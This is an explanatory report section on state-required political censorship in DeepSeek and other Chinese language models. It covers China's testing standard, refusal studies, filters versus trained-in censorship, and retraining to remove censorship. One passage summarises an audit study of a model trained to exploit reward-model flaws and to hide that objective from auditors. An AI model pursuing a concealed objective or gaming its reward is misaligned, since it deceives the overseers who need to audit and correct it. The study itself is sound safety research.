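Fifteen of the twenty methods have some technical basis in commercial use, but none is adequate against a highly capable operator with the resources of a state. This is plausible even for attestation, because a government that runs the service could order a domestic chip maker to certify false servers, attack the hardware in its own data centres and forbid the staff to talk about either. It could also leave the hardware alone and require the operator to run censorship software, and the servers would correctly attest that they were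 running it.

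## DeepSeek: a filter required by the state in a model anyone can download

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose R1 model matched the leading American models in January 2025 at a fraction of their cost. People can use its models through the company's own service, or download the weights and run them on their own computers. Chinese law requires the company to withhold certain political content. Outsiders can examine the downloaded model far more closely than X's ranker or Apple's production models.

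### What the Chinese state tests

The basic rules took effect on 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains that the rules forbid AI-generated content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the internet regulator before launch. In 2024, 238 services completed this process.

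*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the Standardization Administration of China, sets out the tests and has been in force since 1 November 2025. DeepSeek helped draft it, along with Alibaba's cloud company and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The standard lists 31 risks, including discrimination and breaches of privacy. Eight of them come under "socialist core values", a heading that covers subversion and harm to the national image as well as terrorism and pornography.

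| What the testers check | Minimum size of the collection | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data | No minimum | 4,000 items checked by people | At least 96% acceptable |

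Providers also need a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which they must update every week.

The questions a model must answer cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A model fails if it refuses more than 15 out of 300. A provider therefore can't pass by blocking everything political, and has a reason to train its model to give acceptable answers.

The standard is formally a recommendation, and the regulator may demand more. Before the standard was issued, Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions. They also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

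The audit has sample sizes and pass marks, which the EU's platform audits lack, but it checks only that the filter works. Providers write their own question banks, and the tests don't require them to publish the questions, keywords or results. Users are entitled to a summary of the models and algorithms, and to a way to complain.

### The same petition in another city

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The subjects came from censored social media events, human rights reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and BaiChuan, another Chinese model, refused 60% of the time. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

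About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% of the American models' answers. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so technical weakness alone can't explain the gap on more sensitive ones. Pan and Xu stress that their study doesn't prove that regulation caused it.

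Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) isolated the role of politics more cleanly in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, varying only the city names and the word for the government.

| Share of requests refused, in English | China | A foreign democracy | An invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
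| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

DeepSeek refused 90.3% of the requests about China and 11.1% of those about a foreign country. Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise people and 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They even refused 53.7% of requests to organise support for the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media found a similar pattern, in which censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that might lead people to act together. On this evidence, the woman with the dam photo would be more likely to get help with a letter of complaint than with an invitation to a public meeting.

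The letter might fail too, since the models refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four models correctly labelled 95% of the critical ones as not mobilising anyone.

CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* found that Kimi switched to Chinese Communist Party messages in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter, whichever country the question was about. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time in a benchmark of 967 sensitive topics by the German company Aleph Alpha.

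### Whether the language matters

Test results differ on whether Chinese models censor more in Chinese. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. *Controlling information in the age of AI* used more than 100 prompts and reports almost identical results across English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. In a small test of Alibaba's Qwen, Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba’s AI Bias Problem* found that the English answer was closer to the leadership's line than the Chinese one. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that DeepSeek and Qwen refused questions about political figures most often when asked in Arabic.

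Part of the disagreement comes from what each test counts. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and about foreign countries fell from 62 percentage points to about 20. But the models also deflected 23% of the political requests, for example by recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English. An auditor who counted only outright refusals would have missed these deflections.

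The choice of topics matters even more. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) covered a broad range of social issues, so it recorded refusal rates for DeepSeek of only 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. The refusals clustered on subjects sensitive in China.

Models from outside China are also inconsistent across languages. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty, and 15 took measurably different positions in Chinese and English.

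### A filter around the model, or training inside it

DeepSeek has filtered what goes into and comes out of its models, and has also trained the models themselves to withhold some answers.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers sent 646 sensitive topics to R1 through DeepSeek's own service in February and March 2025. The service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. This message most likely comes from software around the model, which is not included in the downloadable weights. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* describes keyword filters of this type, which make users restart the conversation if a forbidden word appears in the question or the answer.

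R1's censorship is trained into the model, so it remains when people download it. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that R1 still censored its answers when people ran it privately. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three other models had not flagged as harmful. They used the other models for comparison because an existing set of prompts about China contained many harmful requests, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high had also declined about 83% of that set.

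R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in the censored cases it skipped this step. It gave a stock statement favourable to China in 97.3% of these cases and openly refused to answer in the other 2.7%.

DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1, censored only 13.4% of the same prompts. This suggests that much of the censorship came from R1's later training, not from Chinese text both models learned from. However, the comparison exaggerates the difference, since the researchers selected prompts that R1 had failed to answer.

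Asking the hosted service and a downloaded copy the same question helps separate the effects of filters from those of training. If only the service refuses, a filter is the most likely reason, though the company may also be using a different version of the model or a different system prompt. In 2024, ChinaTalk found that Alibaba's Qianwen and BaiChuan answered differently on Hugging Face than on their platforms for Chinese users, while DeepSeek kept to the Party line on both. The experiments by Liu and colleagues can't separate the two effects.

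### What a download makes possible

An auditor who has downloaded a model can repeat a test years later on the same file. DeepSeek can't recognise the auditor, ban the account or correct embarrassing answers before the test. CAISI works for a government that competes with China, but researchers elsewhere can run its questions, if they have them, on the same published weights. These tests don't establish that DeepSeek's app uses the same file.

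Outsiders can also experiment on the model directly. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) examined a smaller version of R1 with 70 billion parameters. In one sample, this model had skipped its reasoning in 96% of its refusals. But when the researchers forced it to skip its reasoning, it refused only 3 of 100 questions, so the skipping is mostly a symptom of the censorship rather than its cause. It is still useful for finding censored topics.

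The third possibility is to retrain the model. In February 2025 the US search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained to answer the forbidden questions. The company said that experts identified about 300 censored topics and that it trained the model on 40,000 prompts in several languages. It reported that the resulting model was uncensored and reasoned as well as the original.

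An independent check partly confirmed this. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* found that the uncompressed 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 resisted censorship. But refusals in line with the Party's position returned in a compressed copy, which stored the weights with fewer digits to save memory. The retraining may have covered up the old behaviour without removing it. Lingua Sinica, a publication of the China Media Project, reports that a DeepSeek model retrained outside China could still give problematic answers on Beijing's red lines.

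A company that retrains a model also chooses the new answers and could add a bias of its own. Since the original and retrained weights are both public, outsiders can at least compare them.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Users can see when a model refuses to answer, but a model could also pursue an aim that no single answer reveals, such as making local officials look competent. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues), which Anthropic published in March 2025, tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden aim.

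Researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn a high score from a reward model, which is software that scores a language model's answers during training. They gave it documents describing invented flaws in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and it began adding chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. They also trained it not to admit what it was doing.

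Four teams that knew nothing about the training had three days to investigate. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They searched the data, questioned the model, and used tools that break its internal activity into recognisable concepts. The fourth team could only send the model questions and did not find the objective.

Only one team was in that position, so its failure could be due to its methods as much as its access. The planted objective may also have been easier to find than one that arises naturally. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* makes this criticism of planted behaviour in general, and instead uses Chinese models that already withhold facts they have learned.

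Auditors of DeepSeek's model have the weights but not the training data, so they have less information than the three successful teams had. Theory also shows that a developer can plant some kinds of behaviour that no practical amount of testing will reveal.

### Should censorship be verifiable?

DeepSeek could in principle commit to its keyword list, log every change and prove that its servers apply the list to everyone. People disagree about whether this would be desirable.

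In a 2018 report on AI, David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, called on companies to make their code fully auditable and to publish the results of audits. Human rights law allows a government to restrict speech only under rules that people can know in advance. If the rules are secret, nobody can show that an official has gone beyond them. With a public log, a lawyer could point to the day someone added "dam crack" to the list and ask which law allowed it.

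Exposing censorship can also weaken it directly. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, studied China's overnight block of Instagram in 2014. Millions of users noticed the block, acquired software to bypass it, and then used that software to reach other forbidden sites. Pan and Xu warn that people may not notice censorship by a chatbot, because it takes the form of an apology or a false claim. Proof that a filter had removed something would make the censorship noticeable.

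In their satire *A Mulching Proposal* (2019), Keyes, Hutson and Durbin attacked the idea that procedure can redeem a harmful system. They imagined an algorithm that selects old people to be turned into food, then made it fairer, more accountable and more transparent while the killing continued. Similarly, DeepSeek could prove that it suppresses information about the Tiananmen massacre equally for every user, which would satisfy the demand to treat everyone alike. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Goodman and Trehu warn that a weak audit can give a harmful system unearned credibility.

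Verification could also make censorship more reliable. The Chinese state depends on companies to censor and must check that they do. The Standardization Administration of China already requires models on users' devices to include a module that screens answers with tools such as keyword lists, keeps logs and downloads new keywords when the device is online. The kind of attestation Apple's servers use could prove to the regulator that nobody had switched the module off. It would remove the leeway that let Qianwen and BaiChuan answer differently outside their Chinese platforms.

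The two sides are partly arguing about different proofs. Publishing the list, or telling users which rule blocked an answer, would mainly help the people DeepSeek censors. A proof that the filter ran on every request would mainly help the government that ordered the filter, which could also override any technical safeguard meant for users. Tests on downloaded weights largely avoid the problem of legitimacy, because researchers don't need DeepSeek's cooperation and don't issue it a certificate. But publishing the questions that got through the filter can also help the regulator decide what to block next.

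Kaye's argument is strongest where someone can act on what an audit finds. X can challenge the European Commission in court, even though the Commission is secretive, but a Chinese user who proved that DeepSeek had blocked a lawful question could complain only to DeepSeek or to the regulator that requires the filter.
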